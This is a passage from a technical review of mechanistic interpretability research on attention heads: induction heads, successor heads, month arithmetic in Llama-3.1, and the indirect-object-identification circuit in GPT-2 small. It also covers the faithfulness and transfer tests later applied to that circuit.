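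This result seriously weakens the claim that induction heads account for most few-shot learning in large models. It doesn't contradict the ablations in small attention-only models, which measured the loss on ordinary text. A head that helps a model repeat names and phrases can greatly reduce that loss and still contribute little to a few-shot task like "tree → trees".

Evidence from training may also support a larger role for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training, and they speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, induction heads could be important for acquiring few-shot learning even if they aren't its main mechanism in the finished model. Olsson and colleagues had already considered their case for induction heads stronger for the moment when in-context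 learning appears than for the end of training, when other mechanisms may have taken over. But the order in which the two kinds of head appear doesn't prove that one needs the other. To show that, researchers would have to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

Some induction heads seem to do more than copy. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attends to the next word's counterpart when a text repeats a sentence in another language. Another head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that fit the same template as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal. Both heads also passed the random-token test, so the heads that copy literally may also handle looser kinds of repetition. However, these were selected examples, and the team didn't ablate the heads to see whether the model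 relied on them.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) offers a different account of such abilities. It distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept-level ones, which copy the meaning of a whole word. Suppose a model that splits "waterfall" into "water" and "fall" is about to repeat the word. A token-level head attends to "water", the next token. A concept-level head attends to "fall", the end of the word, where the model has combined the two tokens, and copies the word's meaning.

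When Feucht and colleagues ablated token-level heads, models often paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Concept-level heads mattered for translating words, and token-level heads mattered for copying nonsense. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, so it may do both jobs or belong mainly to the concept-level group. Tests on random tokens can't show which is true, because random tokens have no meaning to carry over.

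### Presence and role

There is strong evidence that transformer language models with two or more layers contain induction heads. Researchers at several organizations have found them in models with different data, architectures and sizes, using a test with a clear prediction. The largest models studied are small by today's standards, but the results give no sign that the heads disappear as models grow.

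Induction heads play different roles in different models and circuits. In a two-layer attention-only model, they are nearly the only means of using earlier text, so removing them removes most in-context learning. A larger model also has function-vector heads, concept-level heads and many MLP layers, so an induction head may account for only a small part of what the model learns from a prompt. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, induction heads have almost the opposite of their usual effect, because they help mark a name as repeated so that later heads can avoid predicting it.

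In the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues followed the development of these heads through training, and Trott compared previous-token heads across seeds. The most direct way to compare the roles of induction heads across models would be to remove them from many models and measure the same abilities in each, from literal copying to few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations come closest to this, and they found that the heads' relative contribution changes with model size.

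## Successor heads, found by reading attention weights

Scoring a head's attention patterns shows only where it attends. What it writes when it attends to a token depends on its OV circuit, a fixed set of weights, so researchers can calculate this output for any token without running the model on a text. In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues (2023) used this calculation to look for heads that map an item in an ordered series to the next, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "3" to "4".

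### From "Monday" to "Tuesday" in the weights

The test needs two matrices besides the head's own. The embedding matrix E holds the vector with which each token enters the residual stream. The unembedding matrix U converts a residual vector into logits at the end of the model. For a token t, the test calculates

s = U · O · V · MLP₀(E_t)

where MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, O and V are the head's output and value matrices, and s is a list with one score for every token in the vocabulary.

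For "Monday" in GPT-2 small, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The embedding matrix gives a vector of 768 numbers for "Monday".
2. The first MLP layer transforms it into another vector of 768 numbers.
3. V compresses this to 64 numbers, the head's internal width, and O expands the result to 768 again. This is what the head would write if it put all its attention on "Monday".
4. U turns that vector into 50,257 scores, one per token.

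The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets the highest score. Researchers repeat this for the other items and calculate

success score = (items whose successor gets the highest score) / (items tested)

For example, a head that gets every day right except Sunday scores 6/7, or 86%, on the days of the week. Gould and colleagues tested numerals, number words, ordinal words such as "first", days, months and letters. If all the items go into one score, long series such as numerals count for much more than the seven days, so a head could do well overall while failing on days.

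The formula includes the first MLP layer because that layer changes the tokens a great deal. Ameisen and Batson (2024) repeated the test at Anthropic and, in *Circuits Updates*, also reported a sharp change in these tokens' representations between the embedding and that layer's output. The formula still leaves out all the layers between the first one and the head, although a head in layer 12, for example, would normally receive a vector that many other components had added to. Ameisen and Batson found that the test gives sensible results even for heads in late layers, which suggests that information about a token's place in its series stays in roughly the same directions as the vector moves through the model.

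### The models searched

Gould and colleagues searched models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families and found successor heads in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They used a cutoff score of 50% and plotted each model's best score, which shows whether the model has a successor head but not how many it has.

Luck can't explain a score above 50%, even though the best of hundreds of heads will always look better than average. A head that ranked the months at random would pick the right one about once in twelve tries, and it would almost never get half of a long list of items right. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) gives a measured baseline for GPT-2 small. Head 1 of layer 9 had a successor score of 87% on the numerals from 1 to 97 and 91% on number words, while the average for all heads was about 3% on both.

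These percentages come from a looser test, though. The same head had a copy score of 59% on the numerals, so the original number was often among its top outputs too. The two scores add up to more than 100%, so they can't both count only the highest-scoring token.

GPT-2 Large was an exception, in which Gould and colleagues found no successor head. GPT-2 small, from the same family, has one, so this result counts against strong universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it. GPT-2 Large may still be able to continue a series, because the test examines one head at a time and the computation could be spread across several heads or happen in the MLP layers.

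Several of the models belong to the same family, so they are weaker evidence than unrelated models would be. Still, this test can use the same calculation for every model, whereas attention scores depend on the test text and neuron comparisons depend on the choice of images. The main practical limit is that each item must be a single token. If a model splits "Wednesday" into two tokens, no single embedding represents it.

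*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later applied the same idea to many other relations. It treats each head as a table of scores from every token to every other token. Researchers can use the table to find which heads carry out a chosen operation, or which operations a given head mainly performs. Smaller models tended to pack more relations into a single head. In Llama-3.1 models, groups of heads share some of their weights, and heads in the same group often implemented the same or similar relations. These differences make it hard to compare the number of heads with a given function between models, even with the same test.

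### How one head increments several series

A head with a separate entry for every pair, from "Monday" and "Tuesday" to "G" and "H", would pass the test. But Gould and colleagues found evidence of a more general method, in which the vector for each item has two parts that add together:

MLP₀(E_t) ≈ v(position) + w(series)

"Monday" and "January" both have position 1 in their series, the days and the months. A head that replaces v(1) with v(2) and leaves the other part unchanged will turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "January" into "February" using the same weights.

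The scores in Anthropic's replication fit this description. In the best head that Ameisen and Batson found, the top output for "1" was "2". Other high-scoring outputs included "two", "second" and "February", which all have position 2 in some series, and "3" and "4", which are in the same series as "2" but at different positions.

Ameisen and Batson then looked for patterns across all the model's heads. For each head, they made a table of the scores from each item to every other item. They used independent component analysis, which Bell and Sejnowski had applied to photographs, to write each table as a weighted sum of a few basic tables. One basic table mapped items to their successors but partly ignored the series, so that "1" led to "2", "two" and "second". Another copied each item. A few others captured the series but ignored the position, for example by mapping every English number word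 or numeral to a nearly even mix of small numbers. The heads with the highest success scores also had the largest weights on the succession table.

Within the representation of position, Gould and colleagues found features that track a number's last digit, or its value modulo 10. One is active for 3, 13 and 23, for example. They report that these mod-10 features underlie incrementing in models of different architectures and sizes. They found the features by training a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP layer for number tokens. Gorton later used the same kind of tool on curve detectors.

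To test whether the heads use these features, they edited them. If x is the vector for "March", f₃ is the feature for 3 and f₇ the feature for 7, the edited vector is

x′ = x − k·f₃ + k·f₇

where k sets the strength of the edit. If the head reads the position from these features, it should now treat "March" as the seventh month and give "August" the highest score. This is a demanding prediction, because features learned from numbers have to change the head's output for a month.

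Many edits gave the predicted item, but others failed. Mod-10 features can't be the whole representation, because January and November (months 1 and 11) have the same last digit, and the head needs other information to tell them apart. Ameisen and Batson also found that their successor heads almost always lowered the scores of items earlier in the same list. An edit that replaces only the last digit may leave other information about the original position in place, which could make it harder to move an item backwards than forwards.

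### One head with several functions

Series like "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" are rare in ordinary text, so Gould and colleagues looked at what else a successor head does. They examined natural text where one such head in a Pythia model helped to predict the next token. Besides incrementing, the head copied earlier tokens and helped to complete acronyms. It also favoured numbers larger than one already mentioned, which is useful in a phrase like "from 1914 to", where the second year has to be later.

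Gould and colleagues call this interpretable polysemanticity because one component does several things, each of which makes sense separately. Incrementing and favouring larger numbers seem closely related, but handling acronyms has little to do with either. The name "successor head" describes the function researchers searched for, which may be only part of what the head does.

They also reported what share of these cases each behaviour made up. These shares describe only the cases where the head is useful, so they are weak evidence of how much it lowers the model's overall loss. Most words in ordinary text don't continue a series, so a head could be essential for dates and numbered lists but barely affect the average loss.

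The study of natural text covered only this head. A successor head in Llama-2 could have the same success score and use the rest of its capacity for other functions.

### Ability and use

The weight test measures what a head would write if it attended to an item, not how the model uses the head. Ameisen and Batson list several ways a high score could be misleading. The head may not attend to the items, or its output may be too small to affect the logits. Its main effect may also come through later components that use its output for something else. The test can also miss components that contribute indirectly.

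To check for these problems, they ran an 18-layer model on whole series such as "1 2 3 4 5", replaced each head's output with its average, and measured how far the logit of the correct next item fell. The three heads that scored highest on the weight test ranked first, third and fifth by this measure, so the test did find heads that this model uses to continue a series. The best head had scored about 80% on the weight test and the second 60%, but that test was slightly easier than a search of the whole vocabulary, because a successor had to beat only the other numbers, letters, days and months.

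It missed the second- and fourth-ranked heads, which are in layers 3 and 5, well before the successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13. Ameisen and Batson suggest that these earlier heads influence where the successor heads attend, or affect later MLP layers. If so, the full circuit for continuing a series includes heads that don't increment anything, just as the circuit for repeated text includes previous-token heads.

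They also tried attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of changing each head without rerunning the model for each one. It agreed with the other methods on the top head but agreed relatively little otherwise. The choice of method can therefore change which heads a study reports, even with the same model and text.

For this replication, Ameisen and Batson used bare sequences and a single model, which they didn't name. They said it would be interesting to see whether the heads are also involved in sentences like "The next day, Tuesday". Anthropic asked readers to treat the replication like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, did ablate heads on successor sequences in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, but chose the heads by their attention patterns rather than by the weight test.

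### Adding months in Llama-3.1

Moving one step along a series is the simplest case of moving any number of steps. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Within one cycle of the series, the model answered 82% correctly for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours.

Feucht and colleagues found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and later converts 14 to February. It doesn't rotate around a circle of months, which had been a natural guess because earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations. The small networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied do add hours on a clock by a similar rotation.

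They located the addition with a form of patching that replaces only part of a residual vector. If h is the vector on the original prompt and h′ the vector on another, they changed h to

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

The columns of R are a few directions chosen by optimization so that the patch has the intended effect. For example, taking only the month from "six months after October" and putting it into "two months after April" should produce "December". Just before the MLP in layer 18, patches could isolate the month and the number of steps with more than 95% success. Just after it, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and patches for the final answer began to work. The layer had apparently combined the two inputs. The circle of months didn't appear at this point in the prompt until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it for the addition.

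Patching between tasks is better evidence than finding directions by optimization, which can sometimes find directions that have the desired effect even if the model doesn't normally use them. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem gave 14. This produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting those where the answer was 100 too high, such as 114. When Llama wrongly answered questions like "twenty months after October", the same patch often showed that it had computed the right sum, 30, but failed to convert it to a month.

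Only 28 of the neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2%, carried out the addition for all the tasks. They fell into groups, and each group dealt with a different period. A feature with period T represents a number n by the pair

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

which returns to the same values every T numbers. For months one might expect a period of 12, but the important periods were those of decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on addition problems alone, then used them to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed as predicted, though only when the researchers made the edited features ten times as strong as normal. They take this as a sign that the features may not fully control the later computation.

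A feature with period 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it carries the same information as the mod-10 features in successor heads. Features with periods 2 and 5 together carry it too, because whether a number is odd or even and its remainder after division by 5 determine its last digit. Researchers could describe this information as ten separate features or as points on a few circles, much as Fel and colleagues replaced a set of curve detectors with a single circle. Two models could therefore look different because researchers described the same information in different ways.

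Successor heads, however, increment in an attention head's OV circuit, while Llama-3.1-8B adds months in an MLP layer. Both findings can hold, because "six months after August" requires combining two numbers, unlike continuing "Monday, Tuesday". Llama may well use its addition neurons for the first task and a successor head for the second. But the study covers only one model, so we don't know whether others add months the same way.

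### Why the last digit recurs

Models of different kinds may all represent the last digit because of how people write numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 repeat at each period. Every model they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, including GPT-2, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, as well as Mamba and older word embeddings, which have no attention heads. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often than their neighbours.

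A peak at period 10 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful about last digits. Fu and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could read the last digit from the embedding. They trained several kinds of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored at chance, even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

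A simple construction from their proof explains how this can happen. Write a number as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and represent it by the single value

e(n) = Ar + Bm

The size of the peak depends only on A. With A = 1 and B = 0, every number ending in 7 has the value 7, and the last digit is easy to read. With B = 3, the value is 10 for 17 and 13 for 27, and 40 falls between them at 12. The average value still differs by last digit, but the ranges of values for different last digits overlap.

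To find out what makes the last digit readable, Fu and colleagues changed the training text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Limiting each sequence to at most two numbers also made the last digit much harder to read. The frequencies of numbers are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but a readable last digit also depends on what appears near each number in real text.

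The last digit of a number can be read from the internal representations of many large language models. Fu and colleagues report classifying it almost perfectly from the embeddings of models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Gould and colleagues found their features one step later, after the first MLP layer, and showed that editing them changes a successor head's output. Shared training text can explain why so many models have the information that a successor head needs, but not why most of the models that Gould and colleagues searched increment with a single attention head, or why GPT-2 Large doesn't.

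## The indirect-object-identification circuit in GPT-2 small, found by intervention

To find out whether a model needs an attention head to get an answer right, researchers have to change the head's output and measure the effect on the prediction, because the head's weights and attention pattern don't show this. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for a complete task, indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They traced the model's answer back through 26 of the 144 heads. Other researchers have since retested the circuit, and their results show how much a circuit can seem to vary even within one model.

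### The task and its score

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Listing the names and discarding any that occurs twice leaves the answer. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random single-token names, places and objects, with the two names in either order.

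They measured performance with the logit difference, which for this prompt is

logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as the grammar of "gave a drink to". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

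### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so it can't show whether the head affected the answer directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure one route at a time, from a sender, which is a head, to a receiver, which is either another head or the final residual vector. The method also requires a second prompt. They used the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Rosa gave a drink to". The model still predicts a name, but no name occurs twice in the prompt.

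1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the second prompt, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLP layers recompute. Record what now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver runs normally.
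4. Compare the logit difference with the original one.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 keeps the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. If the receiver is a head, researchers can patch its queries, keys or values separately, which shows whether the sender influences where the receiver attends or what it copies.

The team worked backwards from the end of the model. They tested every head as a sender to the final vector, found the few that mattered, and used those as receivers in the next round.

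### The circuit on one prompt

The circuit first detects in two ways that "John" occurs twice. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and output its position. Separately, previous-token heads mark "went" as the word after "John", and induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went". In ordinary text this would raise the logit of "went", but here later heads use the induction heads' output as a signal that "John" is repeated.

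At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Their output enters the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary". The name movers copy "Mary" into the prediction.

In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
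|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | marks "John" as repeated |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came before "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | marks "John" as repeated |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | turns name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | mostly "Mary" | raises "Mary" |
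| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | mostly "Mary" | lowers "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | takes over if name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues checked these roles in several ways. A calculation from the weights, much like the later test for successor heads, showed that the name movers copy the name they attend to, which was among their top five outputs in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On random text, heads 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest for attending to the previous token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 had messier patterns, and the team called them "fuzzy".

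The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John", wherever it occurs, or away from the position of the first "John", whatever name is there. To separate the two, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from prompts that changed only one of them. For example, a prompt that begins "When John and Mary went" keeps the repeated name but moves its first occurrence. The results roughly followed

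logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. Reversing the position alone made the model favour "John", with a logit difference of −0.99.

All of this depends on the prompts that the team chose. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for the same connections without any prompts. A head in GPT-2 small can write in only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and it reads from sets of 64 as well. They measured how far the directions that one head writes overlap with those that a later head reads:

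overlap = Σ cos²θᵢ

where the θᵢ are the 64 angles between the two sets of directions. The result is 64 for identical sets and 0 for sets at right angles. Among the strongest links were those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6, and from previous-token head 4.11 to induction heads. But among the 20 strongest links into a later head's values, almost none joined two heads that the researchers had assigned to a class. The duplicate-token heads mainly affect the S-inhibition heads through their values, so this test of the weights supports only part of the circuit. In a new scoring of duplicate-token heads, head 0.5 also replaced 0.10.

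The circuit contains no MLP layers, although the model needs them for this task. Removing either the first MLP layer or all the later ones together reverses the sign of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP layers for future work.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name prompts from the same template. F(X) is the average logit difference when only the heads in X work normally, M is the set of all heads, and C is the circuit.

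For a circuit to be faithful, |F(M) − F(C)| must be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out heads that do the same job as others. The researchers discovered this when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over. They suspected that dropout caused this redundancy, since it switches off random parts of the network during training and so favors networks with backups.

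They therefore added a test of completeness. If someone removes the same set K of heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform alike:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K

There are far too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when the team built K one head at a time, always adding the head with the largest effect from a random sample, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers couldn't explain what the circuit was missing in these cases.

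Minimality requires every head v to matter once some other set K is gone:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some K

Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. Removing S-inhibition head 8.10 after the other three reduced the difference from 1.01 to 0.24, but removing backup head 9.0 reduced it only from 0.45 to 0.41. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the difference from 1.91 to 2.11, but the head still passed the test because the formula counts changes in either direction.

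The researchers also tried a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup, negative and fuzzy ones. It was about as faithful as the full circuit. Tests using random sets and whole classes of heads revealed its incompleteness much more easily than the full circuit's, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both. The circuit's size therefore depends partly on which test researchers care about. It also depends partly on cutoffs, since the researchers chose the eight backup heads with a 2% threshold that they called arbitrary.

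More convincingly, the team used the circuit to predict an error. If the model relies on repetition, repeating both names should cause mistakes. The team inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as one saying she had a good day, before the final sentence about John. On these prompts, the logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not explain the errors.

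### Negative name movers and copy suppression

It seems odd for a model to contain heads that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers reduce the model's confidence, because a confident mistake raises the loss a great deal. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function.

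After "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head does this when the model is about to predict a word already in the text. In the IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which is also in the text, so the head suppresses "Mary" even though it is the correct answer.

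The weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. To test where the head attends, the researchers used as the query the vector that raises a token's logit. For 95.7% of tokens, the head gave its highest attention score to that same token in the text. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, so any head that matches similar vectors might pass this test. The researchers repeated it with ordinary embeddings for both the query and the key, and the match was much less consistent.

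They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. From each token in the text, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowered that token's own logit, and only for the 5% of tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They measured the result as

share explained = 1 − D(kept) / D(removed)

where D(kept) is the divergence from the model's normal predictions after this partial removal, and D(removed) is the divergence after removing the head's whole direct effect. The share came to 76.9%. This is a much broader test than most in this field, because it covers ordinary text and not a single kind of sentence.

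Copy suppression also helps to explain why removing the name movers did so little damage. Without them, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress and the logit difference partly recovers. The two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it. It is still unclear what triggers them. Removing the most obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit, barely affected most backup heads.

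The finding also affects how researchers should compare models. "Negative name mover" describes what head 10.7 does in one kind of sentence, so a researcher who looks for it in another model using only IOI prompts could mistake a general component for part of a mechanism specific to IOI. Across several model families, McDougall and colleagues found that heads that suppress names in IOI also tend to suppress the expected token in repeated random text. These are probably the heads with negative copying scores that Olsson and colleagues noticed in their larger models. Pythia models trained without dropout showed weaker signs of copy suppression, so the behaviour doesn't require dropout.

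### Changing the ablation changes the score

The 87% figure depends on how the researchers disabled the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the circuit, varying one choice at a time. They chose IOI because it was the most studied circuit in any language model.

| Choice | Original method | Alternative | Score with the alternative |
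|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | whole heads | single connections between components | much higher |
| Replacement value | average over three-name prompts | value from one three-name prompt | lower |
| Token positions | circuit specifies positions | circuit covers all positions | lower |
| Prompts in the average | about seven per template | more | higher |
| Order of calculation | average first, then take the percentage | percentage for each prompt, then average | higher |

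The original team had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues ran the test that best represents the original claim, ablating connections and keeping to the specified positions. The median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. A faithful circuit should match the model, so a score above 100% is not a better result.

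The order of calculation affects the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 5 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the full model's gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 200%, which average to 140%.

The circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the prompt.

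In most of these cases no choice of ablation is correct, because the ablation partly defines the task. Different ablations can therefore give different circuits in the same model. Replacing outputs with zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Replacing them with their average over three-name prompts keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in tiny transformers built from a known program. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, and it belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement value came from another input.

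### When both names occur twice

When a prompt repeats both names, the rule of discarding repeated names leaves no name to output, but GPT-2 small was right 77% of the time on such prompts in the original team's test. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inserted either "Mary was happy." or "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench." before the final sentence about John. The table gives average logit differences for 200 prompts of each kind.

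| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit | Connections in that circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | not needed | 110 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 | 120 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 | 130 |

The extra mentions barely lower the original circuit's score, and with three it is more than twice the full model's. The test itself produces this result by ablating the paths from the other mentions of "Mary", because only the second "John" has a path into the duplicate-token heads in the original circuit. The isolated circuit never receives the information that "Mary" is repeated too, so it always suppresses "John". S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but favours "John" by more than two to one in the isolated circuit.

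Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to find a new circuit for each kind of prompt. Both circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 connections into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads for each extra "Mary". The added connections lower the circuit's score, bringing it closer to the model's.

The perfect overlap in heads is partly a result of the method, since the researchers started from the original circuit and looked for additions. They tested all the model's other heads but found no new name mover or S-inhibition head with a large enough effect to include. How the model still picks the right name is only partly clear. Two S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to "John" even in the full model. Previous-token head 2.2 favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

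### How far a circuit transfers between versions of a task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested broader changes than adding a sentence, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, varying the complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or domain (names or single letters).

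For each variant, the researchers used an automatic method to find a circuit from 600 prompts. The method estimates from gradients how much each connection affects the answer, averages these estimates over the prompts and keeps the top 5% of connections. The researchers then tested each circuit on 200 prompts from another variant and compared it with that variant's own circuit. They counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the variation expected from the choice of test prompts.

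| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The overall figure of 43 out of 136 mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied three-quarters of the pairs. In that task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. The IOI results are more relevant here and are worse. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred both ways, six transferred one way, and one didn't transfer at all.

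A one-way result is hard to interpret because the circuit for three people might contain everything needed for two, or the two variants might use different mechanisms that share some parts. The researchers also accounted for chance variation only in the test prompts. They would have needed to repeat the search within each variant to know how much its circuit changes between runs.

Rai and colleagues also measured how many connections two circuits share:

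overlap = connections in both / connections in either

The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Circuits that transferred both ways thus typically shared only about half of their combined connections, and overlap did not distinguish them from circuits that transferred one way. The differences were more regular in entity binding. In Qwen, both overlap and transfer weakened as the positions of the objects asked about grew further apart. The circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

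A circuit can also score high on faithfulness while combining separate mechanisms. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit the researchers found from an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Most of its connections came from the two separate circuits, with 15% found only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both.

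The original IOI circuit could be a mixture of this kind, because it came from 15 templates and both orders of the names. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided averaging altogether by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method starts from a head that attends from one position to another and splits its QK circuit into pairs of directions:

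score = Σ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

Here x and y are the residual vectors at the two positions, uₖ and vₖ are the directions in the kth pair, and σₖ is the pair's strength. Since x and y are sums of what earlier components wrote, the method can compute each component's contribution along each direction. It removes the largest contributions until the head no longer attends to that position, records the components responsible, and repeats this for any heads among them. The method needs only one run of the model and no second prompt.

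In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual IOI prompts formed clear clusters that depended strongly on the order of the names. This fits the earlier findings that faithfulness scores are higher when the repeated name comes first and that head 2.2 is biased toward the first name. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended instead on smaller changes in wording. Circuits averaged 85 components in GPT-2 small, 76 in Pythia-160M and 87 in Gemma-2 2B. The first two models' circuits were similar enough in size that comparing their sizes would not have revealed this difference.

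Franco and colleagues also compared prompts in four languages. The circuits shared components across languages, but the signals between those components often differed. Circuits for related languages were more alike.

### Different connections with the same function

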